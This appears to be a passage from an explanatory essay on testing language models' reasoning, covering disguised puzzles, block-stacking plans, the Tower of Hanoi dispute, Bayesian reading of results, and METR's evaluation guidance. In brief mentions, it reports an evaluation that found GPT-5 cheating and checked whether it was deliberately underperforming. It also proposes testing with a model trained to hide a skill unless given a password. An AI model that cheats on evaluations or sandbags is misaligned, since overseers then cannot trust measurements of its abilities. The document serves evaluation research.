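
| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Numbers making 15 | Numbers making 30 | River story |
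|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% | 99% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95% | 100% | 99% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS | 90% | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 89% | 79% | 84% |

None of the nine models did worse in the number game, where players try to pick numbers that add up to 15, than on the usual tic-tac-toe board, and most did slightly better. Rada and Lisý think this is because the magic square is a famous puzzle that the models had probably seen. The models also wrote more before each move in the number game, and the extra reasoning may have helped.

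If the models had only memorized tic-tac-toe positions, they should have played worse when they didn't recognize the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned tic-tac-toe in 26% of its reasoning summaries for the version with a total of 30, but 99% of its moves were the best available. This is fairly good evidence that it could work out moves from unfamiliar rules, though not conclusive, because a model may recognize a game without naming it in the summary.

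The results also count against the idea of a logic core that needs one exact format, at least for the strongest of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played perfectly in every version. The smaller models give the idea some support, since Flash Lite and Qwen made about a quarter fewer best moves with the river story. But the two models that did worst with the story did very well with the total of 30, while GPT-OSS and GPT-5 nano did worse with the total than with the story. So the difficulty depended on the model as well as the format.

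### A scale of outside help

Rewording a question leaves the whole task to the model, but with a list of legal moves, the model no longer has to work out which moves are legal. When a model succeeds with help, this shows only that it can do the rest of the task. The table is ordered from the least help to the most.

| Help | What the model still has to do | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| New wording with the same information | The whole task | The model had the ability, and the earlier wording hid it |
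| The current board, restated every turn | Find the legal moves and choose one | It can play from a position, but it may not be able to keep track of a game |
| A list of legal moves | Choose one of them | It can judge moves, if it does better than a random choice from the list |
| Error messages and more attempts | Give an acceptable answer eventually | It can use corrections, if it does better than a random player with as many attempts |
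| A description of threats, or advice on strategy | Apply the analysis to the position | It can follow good advice |
| A program that chooses the move | Run the program and copy its answer | It can use a tool, but perhaps can't play at all |

Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy without giving it any of the solution. One hobbyist described a row of a chessboard to one of OpenAI's Turbo models and asked where the white rook was. When the description named the three empty squares before the rook, the model was right about one time in ten. When it just said "three empty squares", the model was right about six times in ten. The second version contained less information, so it can't have given the answer away.

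An interface can hide an ability in the same way. When Rada and Lisý first connected GPT-5 nano to a system that let it consult its past games, it drew none of its test games against the perfect opponent. Most games ended because it gave an invalid move or the program couldn't read its answer. After they made the message format stricter and improved how the system stored and selected past games, it drew 82%. A tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that GPT-5 nano couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

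They then had the model review its own games, move by move, and turn the lessons into about 20 general rules, which they added to its prompt. The share of draws rose to 87%. The rules count as advice, but GPT-5 nano wrote them itself, so it deserves more credit than if a person had written them.

In the draws that kenshin9000 reported, GPT-4 was given a restated board, a list of legal moves and descriptions from an outside program, all together. If those descriptions included which pieces were under attack, the program had done part of the analysis, and the draws are weaker evidence of what GPT-4 could work out by itself. GPT-4 had written that program, which shows skill in programming, but kenshin9000 didn't say in the thread how much guidance it got on what to describe.

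It also matters whether a model runs someone else's program or writes its own. A model that sends each chess position to Stockfish could win without knowing how a knight moves. A model that writes a correct minimax program for tic-tac-toe without help has stated the rules exactly and found a method that works in every position, even if it still overlooks a winning square when it has to answer immediately.

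## Puzzles: block stacking and the Tower of Hanoi

Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a number game and a river crossing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group had already used a harsher disguise, replacing the words for a puzzle's objects and actions and changing nothing else. In 2023 the results gave skeptics some of their best evidence that language models rely on familiar text instead of reasoning.

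### The block-stacking test and its disguise

Colored blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and the solver has to list the moves that produce a given arrangement. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's collection of planning tests, states the rules in ordinary English. You can hold only one block at a time, and you can't pick up a block that has another on top. If a red block is on a green one and you want the green one on the red, you take the red block off, put it on the table, pick up the green block and stack it on the red. A program can check any answer by carrying out the moves.

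In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 600 stacking problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 (35%), and GPT-3.5 solved eight. The researchers also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) solved theirs. The people had seen a worked example first, but GPT-4 did no better with an example, solving 206 problems.

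In the disguised version, "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". A block on the table had the property "planet", and an empty hand was "harmony". The prompt still stated every rule, so a solver could learn that attacking an object requires planet and harmony. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems. When the researchers used random letters and digits as names, it solved none. With a worked example, it solved 26 problems with the substituted words and 12 with the random names.

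Renaming makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. Drew McDermott introduced disguises like these into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked on any kind of problem.

The new names didn't change how the rules in the prompt fitted together, so they should hardly have mattered if GPT-4 had found its plans by applying those rules. The fall from 210 to one is what we would expect if it had relied instead on the many texts it had read about picking things up and stacking them, because the new names would have made that reading useless. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching.

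The result shows that GPT-4 depended on familiar words. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 did no reasoning, because familiar words can help with reasoning. People easily remember that they need a free hand to pick something up, but someone who has just read that attacking requires planet and harmony will have to keep checking the rules.

The group's next test dealt with part of this objection by giving GPT-4 the disguised problems together with a translation of the new names back into the old ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 still solved only 10%. Language models translate well, and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the plain problems, so it seems to have had both the abilities it needed but seldom combined them. This is better evidence against GPT-4 than the renaming alone. To find out where it went wrong, a tester could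 have asked it to write out the translation and then given it the translated problem in a new conversation.

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (August 2023), Konstantine Arkoudas made the much stronger claim that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance". His evidence was a small set of hand-made problems with few trials of each. Failures on such problems can show that GPT-4 reasons unreliably. But to show that it never reasons, Arkoudas also had to show that the flashes of brilliance came from something other than reasoning, and a few conversations can't do that. The renaming test at least lets us compare two explanations of GPT-4's successes.

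### Block-stacking and planning scores since GPT-4

The first three rows of the table use the group's 600 block problems. The last two use a much harder set of 360 planning tasks, so only the gap between the plain and disguised scores can be compared across the two sets.

| Model | Plain names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
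| GPT-5 | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 64% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first to do well on the disguised problems. It solved 37% when the names were random strings. For that test, the researchers also switched from English to a formal planning language, which may have made the problems harder.

Kambhampati's group soon found other weaknesses in o1-preview. It solved only 24% of 110 problems that had up to 20 blocks and required at least 20 moves. Marcus cited this decline in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning* as another sign that the models lacked abstract reasoning. The group also gave o1-preview 100 impossible problems. The model recognized 27 as impossible, but wrote a complete and necessarily wrong plan for 54.

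Later models handle much larger problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planning program they tried solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per task. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152.

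Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognized four of the eight kinds of disguised task, including block stacking, from their rules alone. Corrêa and colleagues pointed out that it might then have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. But disguising the tasks lowered its total only from 141 to 134 (5%) on the four kinds it never recognized, compared with 104 to 97 (7%) on the four it did. So recognition can't explain why Gemini did so well. Working out from the rules that "attack" must mean "pick up" is also a kind of reasoning, and GPT-4 couldn't do as much even when it was given a translation.

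Two other experiments suggest that familiar wording still helps. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) turned block problems into an unfamiliar task about graphs (networks of points and links). Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro still performed well, though not as well as with blocks. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 block problems five times, first with the original names and then with another quarter of them replaced each time. It solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16. The problems were easy, but the test isolates the effect of the names because nothing else changed. Familiar names helped Qwen, but it could solve many of the problems without them.

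Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in 2023 that reasoning "should be robust to name change", and Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to that standard. The 2023 result was true of GPT-4, but it did not reveal a lasting limit of language models.

### Apple's test with the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple revived the dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles, and made the puzzles longer instead of changing the names.

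The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move *n* discs, you first have to move all but the largest onto the spare peg, then move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. So if T(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* discs, T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, two take three, three take seven, and in general T(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. The method is the same for any number of discs, but the solution quickly gets long, with 255 moves for eight discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

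Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs. With seven it succeeded less than 80% of the time, and with eight it almost never did. The other models had a similarly sharp drop in accuracy. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limits.

Claude must have become less reliable on each move in the larger puzzle, because a constant error rate doesn't explain such a sudden collapse. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so a constant error rate would roughly square the chance of success. A model that solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles would still solve about 64% of the eight-disc ones.

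Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the entire solution for ten, because the ten smallest discs have to move out of the way first. A model following the method consistently would have made the same opening moves in both cases, so the earlier error with twelve discs is good evidence that Claude was not doing so.

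In another test, the researchers put the method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same point.

Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" in his newsletter post *A knockout blow for LLMs?* and credited Kambhampati with finding the same kind of problem in o1. He wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote" if they could not solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved with a computer program in 1957.

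Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight discs. He argued, much as he had to Alexander about arithmetic, that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't limit a machine with gigabytes of it. It is reasonable to demand that reliability of a useful machine, but if many intelligent people fail the same test, a model's failure can't show that it lacks general intelligence of the human kind.

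Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, gave Marcus a better argument. He said the point was that the models' process was not logical, since even giving them the written method did not help. He was not claiming that people have no limits.

### The replies to Apple

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Alex Lawsen had the main idea, ran the experiments, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.

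Lawsen's first objection was that a complete solution may not fit in a model's answer. Fifteen discs would need about 328,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, five times the 64,000-token limit Apple set for Claude. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. Willison also said that testers can enlarge the puzzles until models run out of output tokens.

This is a good objection to the results for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those for more than twelve discs. But a solution for eight discs takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggested that the models had ended their answers early. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight discs, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 of 255. If the models had only stopped early, the moves they did list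 would have been correct.

The second objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is also there. Lawsen was right that Apple had tested six or more pairs with a boat for three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, and had counted every answer as a failure. The Apple researchers dropped those cases, saying that so many pairs needed a larger boat, but pointed out that the models had mostly begun to fail with only three pairs, when the puzzle can be solved.

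The third objection was that the models could produce a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, wrote correct ones in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give reliable success rates, but there is little reason to doubt that these models can write such a program.

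Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared using one to a student using software in an exam on integration. They were right that reproducing a well-known program is weak evidence of reasoning. But the program does contain the exact method, so the models' difficulty was in carrying it out, not in knowing it. Apple's own experiment supports this, because writing the method in the prompt didn't help, as we would expect if the models already knew it.

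Critics had made a similar point about that experiment, so the Apple researchers repeated it with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers. The written method did not help there either. This suggests that these models were generally weak at carrying out long procedures.

Lawsen also noticed that Apple asked the models to solve the block-stacking puzzle in the fewest moves, although its checking program accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest plan is much harder than finding one that works, so the prompt may have made the models attempt a harder problem than the one Apple scored. The Apple researchers did not answer this point in their list of replies.

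Marcus dismissed the whole rebuttal in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, where he reported that it had begun as a joke and contained mathematical errors. Lawsen did have to correct a calculation of how many tokens each move needs. But the impossible river crossings were a mistake in Apple's paper, whatever Lawsen's reasons for writing.

### Repeating the puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. No single answer had to be long, but Gemini still failed consistently at around eight discs, so output limits don't explain the collapse.

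The river-crossing results were very different. When the researchers used only solvable cases, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but they follow a simple pattern in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences work. It had little difficulty with the small puzzles that the models Apple tested had failed, so even in 2025 not all reasoning models failed on them.

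One experiment suggests that losing track of the discs was not the only reason the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that showed the position after each move and blocked illegal moves. The models failed with fewer discs than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often cycled through the same positions. However, the researchers ran each test only once.

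With enough supporting machinery, a system based on language models can avoid these errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved the puzzle with twenty discs in more than a million moves, without a mistake. Because the whole system produced this result, it is only weak evidence of what one model can do alone.

The planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues are more informative about individual models. Without tools, GPT-5 wrote a correct 1,729-step plan for a task about elevators. This plan is longer than the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi solution, although the elevator task may require less care at each step. Apple's finding holds for the models it tested, and the Spanish group found the same weakness in another model, but the weakness is not a general limit on how many correct steps a language model can write.

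### How people cope with disguised puzzles

Simon, whose 1957 program Marcus had cited, also studied how people solve the Tower of Hanoi. He and his colleagues rewrote it as stories about monsters holding globes of different sizes. In one version the monsters pass the globes to each other, and in another they keep their globes but change the sizes. The possible moves in the two versions correspond exactly, yet people took about twice as long to solve the one with changing sizes. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Simon compared more versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle with discs and pegs.

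Later researchers attributed much of the difference to memory. People can see that a large disc doesn't belong on a small one, but they have to remember a rule about which monster may change its globe. When a puzzle's appearance makes its rules obvious, people have more attention left for planning.

These results undermine the simplest form of the argument from renaming. People reason about monsters and globes, but much more slowly than about discs and pegs. So a drop in performance after a puzzle is disguised doesn't show that the solver wasn't reasoning. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random strings, but it still solved nearly as many tasks.

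But the human results don't fully excuse GPT-4's failure. Kotovsky and his colleagues measured how long people took, while the number of problems GPT-4 solved fell from 210 to one. The monster stories also changed how people had to picture the moves, whereas Kambhampati's group replaced only the words. And a person given a translation of the new names could rewrite the problem in the old ones and solve it as before, but the translation didn't help GPT-4 much.

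The most useful comparison would be to give people the disguised block problems, since Valmeekam and colleagues gave them only the plain version. If most people who can solve a problem about picking up blocks can also solve it, given enough time, when it is reworded in terms like attack, planet and harmony, then GPT-4's sharp drop in performance shows a real difference from human reasoning. If most of them give up, the test doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked an ability that people have.

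## How much one failure or one success proves

GPT-4's failure on the disguised block problems is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often a capable solver would fail them. The same question arises for every test in the dispute, and some arithmetic with invented figures shows how much the answer affects what one result proves.

In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 100 have a certain skill, and the other 100 lack it and always fail tests of it. A model picked at random therefore has a 50% chance of lacking the skill. If a prompt is so poor that 90 of the capable models fail too, 100 of the 190 failures come from models without the skill, so one failure raises that chance to only 53%. If the tester instead tries a well-chosen set of prompts and only 10 of the capable models fail them all, 100 of the 110 failures come from models without the skill, so failing the whole set raises the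 chance to 91%.

A model without the skill may still pass a test from memory. Suppose that 90 of the 100 capable models pass. If 30 of the others pass from memory, a model that passes is 75% likely to have the skill (90 of 120). If only one of the others does, the likelihood is 99% (90 of 91).

These figures come from Bayes' theorem. Each result multiplies the odds by a ratio, which is how often one kind of model produces that result divided by how often the other kind does. A failure with the poor prompt has a ratio of only 1.1, while a pass that memory can hardly explain has a ratio of 90. When the prompt lists the legal moves, a legal move has a ratio of about 1, because a program with no knowledge of chess can also pick from the list.

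Repeating a poor test adds little evidence, because a prompt that fails to reveal a skill once will probably fail again. If the attempts were independent, ten failures in a row with the poor prompt would raise the chance that the skill is absent to 74%. When the same prompt causes every failure, ten count for little more than one. Testing with ten different prompts would provide more evidence.

The starting odds also matter, so two people can reason correctly from the same failure and still disagree. Someone who was 90% sure that a model had the skill should, after it fails the well-chosen prompts, think it 53% likely that the model lacks it. Someone who was already 90% sure that the model lacked it should now be 99% sure.

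### Legal moves and legal games

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, which leaves out reliability. In one early test of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 99.7% of the model's chess moves were legal. At that rate, it would get through a 40-move game without an illegal move about 89% of the time (0.997 to the power of 40), if the errors are independent. To do so in 99% of such games, it could make only one illegal move in about 4,000.

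In practice the errors are not independent. *A chess game against GPT-4* includes an account from a tester who ran hundreds of games against Stockfish and found that the model played much worse in late middlegames and endgames, even with a fresh prompt every turn. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, GPT-5 gave illegal moves in 34% of all positions but in at least 70% of the least familiar ones. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which positions the testers chose.

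Late errors make it risky to extrapolate from short games. Suppose a model makes no illegal moves in its first 30 turns and then has a 1.2% chance of making one each turn. Over 40 turns, an average of 99.7% of its moves are legal, and 89% of its games have no illegal moves. Over 60 turns, only 70% of its games have none, whereas a steady rate of 99.7% would predict 84%.

Errors can also cluster in the same games, because a model that is tracking the board incorrectly is likely to make another illegal move. At a rate of 0.3%, 100 games of 40 moves would contain 12 illegal moves. If these came three to a game, only four games would be affected. The rate per move therefore doesn't determine how many games are free of illegal moves, so a tester has to count those games directly.

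Both sides could cite the chess record of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* describes the model as capable of playing legally from start to finish, but also reports illegal moves in 16% of its games, although most of these were results such as "1-0" rather than moves. A program that knew nothing about the rules would almost never produce thousands of legal moves, so the record is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned a great deal about them. It is also evidence that the model was less reliable than a person who knows the rules, though how much less depends on whether the "1-0" answers count. The enthusiasts compared the model with a program that can't play, while Marcus compared it with a competent player.

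Illegal moves are weaker evidence about what is inside the model. One of Balogh and Jelasity's tests suggested that a model can contain the information needed to reject an illegal move and still make it. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) calls the contrast between fluent moves and lost pieces "close to a direct empirical case" for pattern-matching without a world model, but that would follow only if models that keep a record of the board seldom made illegal moves.

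### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists faced this problem before language models existed. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with that knowledge. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines.

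A subject can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because something else gets in the way. Psychologists try to tell which by removing the possible obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or that they control their hands poorly. When researchers showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared at them longer than at supported objects, as if surprised. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability.

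The chess case study removed an obstacle in the same way, by replacing conversation with the game record. GPT-3.5 then played longer legal games, which shows that its early failures were at least partly failures of performance.

Firestone also described ways to compare people and machines more fairly, with examples drawn mostly from programs that classify images. One is to give people the machine's limitations. An image program that had to choose from a fixed list of labels called a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle, which seemed bizarre until researchers took that restriction into account. People who had to choose from a few of the same labels tended to agree with the program more often than chance would predict.

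In chess, the fair human comparison for a model that sees only the moves is someone playing blindfolded, although the model can reread the whole game record at every turn and a blindfolded player has to remember it. The person who wrote the case study had spent at least a thousand hours on chess and expected to play only slightly better than 1000 Elo blindfolded over 30 moves. A reader added that people on Lichess can try again after an illegal move and can click on a piece to see where it may go, so people make few illegal moves in online games partly because of the website.

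Some models still fail after every reasonable allowance has been made for them. Firestone gives the example of nine image networks that could hardly judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. Firestone concluded that these networks really lacked the ability, but granted that another test might conceivably reveal it.

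An untried prompt might always work, which can make a claim of hidden ability impossible to refute. Someone who answers every failure by saying that nobody has found the right prompt yet is assuming that capable models fail as often as incapable ones. Failures then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't count against the claim. A skeptic who attributes every success to memorized text makes the same mistake with successes. To make a claim of hidden ability testable, its proponents have to specify a prompt that brings out the ability in new cases, or at least say how much unsuccessful searching would count against the claim.

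### What each side accepted as evidence

Both sides relied on selected examples. Marcus and Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would fail, and Bubeck and his colleagues chose which of their exchanges with GPT-4 to print. Selection makes it easy to show either a failure or a success. If a model answers 95% of a critic's questions correctly, the critic has a 92% chance of finding at least one failure in 50 independent questions. If a model draws 2% of its games against Stockfish, an enthusiast who runs 100 games has an 87% chance of getting at least one draw to post.

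The number of trials ranged from one game, in which ChatGPT's queen jumped over a knight, to Acher's 878 games. Marcus asked about methods and numbers when others reported legal play, but often offered single examples himself. This is partly justified, because one illegal move refutes the claim that a model always plays legally, while one legal game can't establish it. But Marcus also used his examples to argue that models had not formed a proper model of the rules, which required the controls he asked others to provide.

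The amount of information disclosed varied just as much. The chess case study published every GPT-3.5 game played with the special prompt, while the surviving copy of kenshin9000's thread contains no drawn games, and OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret.

Retries can change a result as much as the prompt does. In *A chess game against GPT-4*, the tester told the model which illegal moves it had tried, and ended the game after a few failed attempts. The model finished about one game in 40. When the tester also listed all the legal moves on the second and third attempts, the model finished about one in ten.

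Retries also weaken the evidence from a success. In the earlier example, where memory gave an incapable model a 30% chance of passing, one pass made it 75% likely that the model had the skill. If testers allow five independent attempts and count the best, the incapable model passes 83% of the time, and a pass makes it only 55% likely that the model has the skill.

Few of the testers measured what people could do, though Valmeekam and his colleagues gave 50 people a block-stacking problem. Marcus wrote in 2023 that people can learn games like chess from modest amounts of explicit instruction, but he cited no measurement of how often beginners break the rules after such instruction. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Marcus can avoid this objection by comparing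 the model with a calculator instead of with a person, but then he is measuring how useful it is, not how humanlike.

### How evaluators test models now

Organizations that test AI for dangerous abilities have a practical reason to interpret failures correctly, since a company may release a model because it failed their tests. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines that divide failures into three kinds:

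- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples are bugs, refusals and mistakes in simple formatting.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as struggling to use information from earlier in the text.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others.

METR advises evaluators to improve the model's prompts and tools on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks with a suitable number of runs and limit on the text it may produce. They should correct spurious failures even during the final test, but real failures count if good-faith efforts on the practice tasks didn't remove them.

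Many failures in the dispute fit these categories. Carlini's castling problem was spurious, because adding a space fixed it. METR counts trouble with arithmetic as a real failure when the model has to do the arithmetic without code, but as a tradeoff when it could have written code. Whether Marcus and Davis's complaint about multiplication is out of date depends on much the same distinction.

METR also addressed claims that nothing can refute. It said evaluators should state that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and ideally another team should then try to raise it. Evaluators should also find specific evidence of memorization, such as long passages copied from a known solution, before dismissing a high score as memorized. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

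METR could not put a confident upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1 models in the time it had access, partly because many of the failures still looked fixable. Evaluators now also have to consider whether a model is failing on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, but found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to show whether the results were misleading.

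Academic papers often leave out the details that such judgments require. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. Only 18% of the full texts gave the date of the test, and only 21% of those that tested reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. About half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available, but much of the measured gap depends on estimated test dates. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was about a third as large. The audit also does not show that better models would have passed.

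METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the time humans need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures capability, since a tool that fails half the time would not satisfy Marcus. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

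The horizon also depends on how evaluators count human failures. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The same calculations changed the horizons' doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimates of a trend, like the one Alexander relied on, can therefore be more robust than estimates of how models compare with people at a given time.

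Comparing models with humans is becoming expensive as the tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having specialists attempt 50 tasks twice each, at 32 hours per attempt, would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

The full title of METR's November 2026 report on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that their abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving where a program can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that require judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the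 model-designed evaluations useful, though they rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar". On tasks like these, evaluators also have to assess whoever judges the answers, which isn't necessary in chess because a program can check every move.

### A fair test

The procedure below combines METR's guidance with the controls that were missing in 2023. It uses legal chess as the example.

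1. **State the claim with a number.** "The model can play legal chess" might become "The model finishes at least 95% of its games without an illegal move, given only the game record." Each side writes down in advance which results would change its mind.
2. **Identify the system.** Record the model's exact version, the date, the settings and any tools. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* also recommends publishing the tasks and the details of elicitation, unless that would be dangerous.
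3. **Separate practice from testing.** Both sides try prompts on practice games, with the same limits on time and money, and then fix their choices. The test games begin with random legal moves, so that the model can't rely on memorized openings.
4. **Measure the help in each prompt.** Give a random player and a simple chess program the same information and the same number of retries.
5. **Test the procedure itself.** Try it on a model that is known to play legally but has been trained to hide this unless it sees a password, and on one that never learned chess. How often each passes gives a rough idea of the two rates that the arithmetic with the 200 models had to invent.
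6. **Play enough games.** Even 300 clean games in a row would only show, with about 95% confidence, that the model breaks the rules in fewer than 1% of games. Report results by length of game, with and without retries.
7. **Test people under similar conditions.** They should know the rules and see the game record, but have no board and no website that blocks illegal moves.
8. **Publish every game and explain every failure.** Separate unreadable answers from moves that break the rules.
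9. **Let another team try to improve the score.** Give it a fixed budget and new test games. If it succeeds with a prompt that gives no extra help, the first team's failures were partly due to elicitation. If it doesn't, anyone who still believes in a hidden ability has to propose a new prompt and test it.
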